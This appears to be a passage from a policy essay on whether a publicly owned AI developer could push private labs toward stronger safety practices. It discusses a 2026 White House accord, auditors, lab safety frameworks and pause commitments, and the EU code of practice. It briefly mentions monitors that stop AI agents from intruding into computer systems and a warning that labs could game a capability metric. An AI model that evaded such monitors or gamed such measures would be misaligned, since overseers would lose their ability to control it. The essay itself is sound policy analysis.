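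*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies each promised strong internal controls, an independent auditor to check them, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Some of the companies had already adopted or promised some of these measures.

The industry had a large part in setting the terms of the Trump AI accord. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly drafted it, and Microsoft and Amazon attended the event without signing, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*.

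On December 3 the White House and the six companies agreed that by December 31, 2026 each company would form an internal safety team, hire its auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, describes controls meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, much like the monitor in the example. By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have "minimum internal standards" for these controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting.

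The standards are internal, and the White House has announced a deadline for them but no common content, so each company can apparently write its own. One lab might require stopping an agent the moment it enters a forbidden system, while another might require recording the event and reviewing the records once a month. An auditor could truthfully report that both labs had met their own standards.

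A public developer could give these auditors something to compare the labs with. If it had run a monitor for a year and published how many intrusions the monitor stopped and how many false alarms it raised, auditors, board members and journalists could ask why a private lab's controls stopped fewer intrusions. The lab would not have to change anything, but it would find a weak standard harder to defend.

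The auditors might not ask private labs to match a public developer's safety practices. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) points to a loophole over who audits the auditors, though her firm sells AI assessments and would probably benefit from stricter rules. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges are also still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

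The accord suggests that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time, but the administration does not seem to be in a hurry to do so. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the day of the signing, Trump promised he would neither limit AI's development nor support calls for guardrails, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Even Alex Pascal, who helped write the national security case for public AI, told the Associated Press that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between labs would reduce the danger.

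### Private labs that led by example

No public developer has tried to set safety norms for frontier AI, so the nearest evidence comes from private labs that have tried. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into levels by how dangerous their abilities were and described the safeguards each level required. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models reached a level before that level's safeguards were ready.

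Anthropic's main rivals published safety policies similar to its own. OpenAI released its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Meta, Amazon and Microsoft published theirs in February 2025, and xAI released a draft the same month.

Anthropic's example probably influenced the form of these documents, but governments had a lot to do with the timing. Before an international summit in November 2023, Britain asked the leading labs to publish their safety policies. At another summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before a third summit in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI all published theirs that February.

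A safety framework is easy for a lab to keep until it requires the lab to give something up. The promise to pause was the most demanding part of Anthropic's policy, and in February 2026, after 29 months, the company dropped its commitments to pause even if other labs did not. Critics still held the change against Anthropic in November, when the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling it "not a safe AI company", as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*.

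The EU's code contains a duty that resembles the abandoned promise. Signatories may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Otherwise they must hold it back, restrict it or add safeguards, and then assess it again. Each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk but must justify them to the AI Office, so it is easier for a company to set generous limits than to ignore the ones it has set.

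### Copied documents and changed conduct

Anthropic later slowed down on its own. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that smaller-scale research would continue.

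On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limits only as they show that their safeguards are adequate. They offered to negotiate but did not offer a matching delay. They suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's results and offered to collaborate, but warned that labs could easily game the measure.

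In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave a median estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days. That is about 5 to 7 percent of the time Anthropic had given up, which was at least 42 days of training on its largest model. A small effect is expected when one lab delays one kind of work and its rivals continue.

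The estimate depends on the forecasters' model and does not measure every benefit. Six weeks of security work might prevent a theft, and the announcement might make an agreement between labs more likely. But the delay was expensive for Anthropic and achieved little by itself, which helps explain why a private company would not want to promise such pauses in advance.

OpenAI has also held back its own models. Rugaber and colleagues report that it halted the release of a new one over safety concerns the day before the White House accord, and that Altman said pacing its progress sometimes meant not training a model. The halt came two months before Anthropic announced its delay, so OpenAI was not copying Anthropic. The frameworks may still have contributed, because a company that has publicly promised to test its models against a standard will find it harder to release one that fails.

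Evidence that a rival had matched a leader would have to show that it gave up time, money or customers soon after the leader did, and that it had no other reason to, such as an accident or a government deadline. The spread of safety frameworks is not such evidence, because publishing one requires little sacrifice and governments had asked for them. If a public developer published how long it tested every model before release, outsiders could more easily see whether private labs' testing times moved towards its own.

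### What public ownership would add

Anthropic's record suggests that a public developer might be better able to delay models and try new safeguards. A private lab that delays a model must still pay for staff and data centres, and it may lose customers to rivals. A public developer with a secure budget could wait six weeks, or six months, without losing its funding. It could also test safeguards that no private lab would try first, including those that benefit only outsiders.

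A public developer might also keep its promises for longer. Anthropic could drop its commitments to pause by changing its own policy. If a law required a public developer to test every model for three months before release, its managers could not drop the test when it became inconvenient.

A public developer could share its evidence with regulators without worrying about trade secrets, and government departments might trust its tests enough to put them in their contracts. In court, though, public ownership could weaken the evidence. The company that put radios on its tugs was in the same business as its rivals, so they could hardly claim that a towing company couldn't afford them. A private lab could answer that taxpayers had paid for the public developer's monitor, just as private utilities complained that taxpayers subsidized the TVA's rates.

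The public developer could reduce this problem by reporting what a private lab would have paid for the same work. If a national laboratory gave it $8 million of computing, it should add the market price of that computing to the cost of the monitor. The cost of delay would be harder to estimate, because a public developer doesn't lose customers when it waits.

Public ownership would not extend a government's power to labs abroad. European law covers foreign companies that offer their models in the EU, but an American court could do little about a lab with no assets or customers in the United States. No Chinese company appears on the Commission's list of signatories. A public developer might help foreign labs that want to be careful by publishing its results and sharing its methods for free, but it could not force careless labs to change.

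Public ownership would not protect safety practices from politicians either. The TVA's board reversed its decision to close two coal plants soon after President Trump's nominees joined it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the White House's terms for private labs as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A public developer whose directors could be dismissed by the same president might receive similar instructions. If it then weakened its safeguards, private labs could cite this to justify weakening theirs. A law setting out the developer's duties would give some protection, but Congress could change the law or cut the developer's budget.

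### Whether private labs "must" match

Supporters of public AI claim that companies would have to match a public developer's practices, and European regulation could make this true. A public developer might invent a better test for dangerous abilities, show that other labs can afford it, and let independent experts confirm that it works. If the AI Office then accepted the test as the state of the art, a signatory that kept using a worse one would be breaking the code and might be breaking the Act. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission could now fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, many times the cost of almost any test.

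Few leading labs would want to give up European customers to avoid a test. Once they had developed the test for Europe, using it elsewhere would cost little extra, especially if they sold the same model everywhere. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) also argues that the code gives developers a powerful incentive to adopt measurably safer practices.

The case against the claim is that a public developer doesn't itself compel private labs to do anything. A customer, court or regulator has to do that, and each may decide not to. They can also act without a public developer. The tug company with radios was apparently private, and the EU's drafters found most of their precedents in private labs' documents. A public developer adds little by adopting a practice that a private lab has already shown to work.

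The claim is also weakest for the practices that might matter most. A regulator can fairly easily require a test that takes two weeks and costs $1 million. Requiring every lab to train its next model more slowly is much harder, because nobody can show in advance how much harm the delay would prevent, and a lab abroad might use the time to catch up. Hand's formula has the same difficulty, since a court can't compare the burden of a delay with the expected harm if experts disagree enormously about how likely that harm is.

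Private labs are likely to have to match a public developer on inexpensive practices that outsiders can check, wherever a regulator is willing to enforce them. The evidence suggests that they would not match a public developer that slowed down. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and when it later delayed a model, its closest rival offered to discuss common limits but kept its own schedule. A public developer could wait longer than Anthropic did, but its rivals would have much the same reasons to continue.
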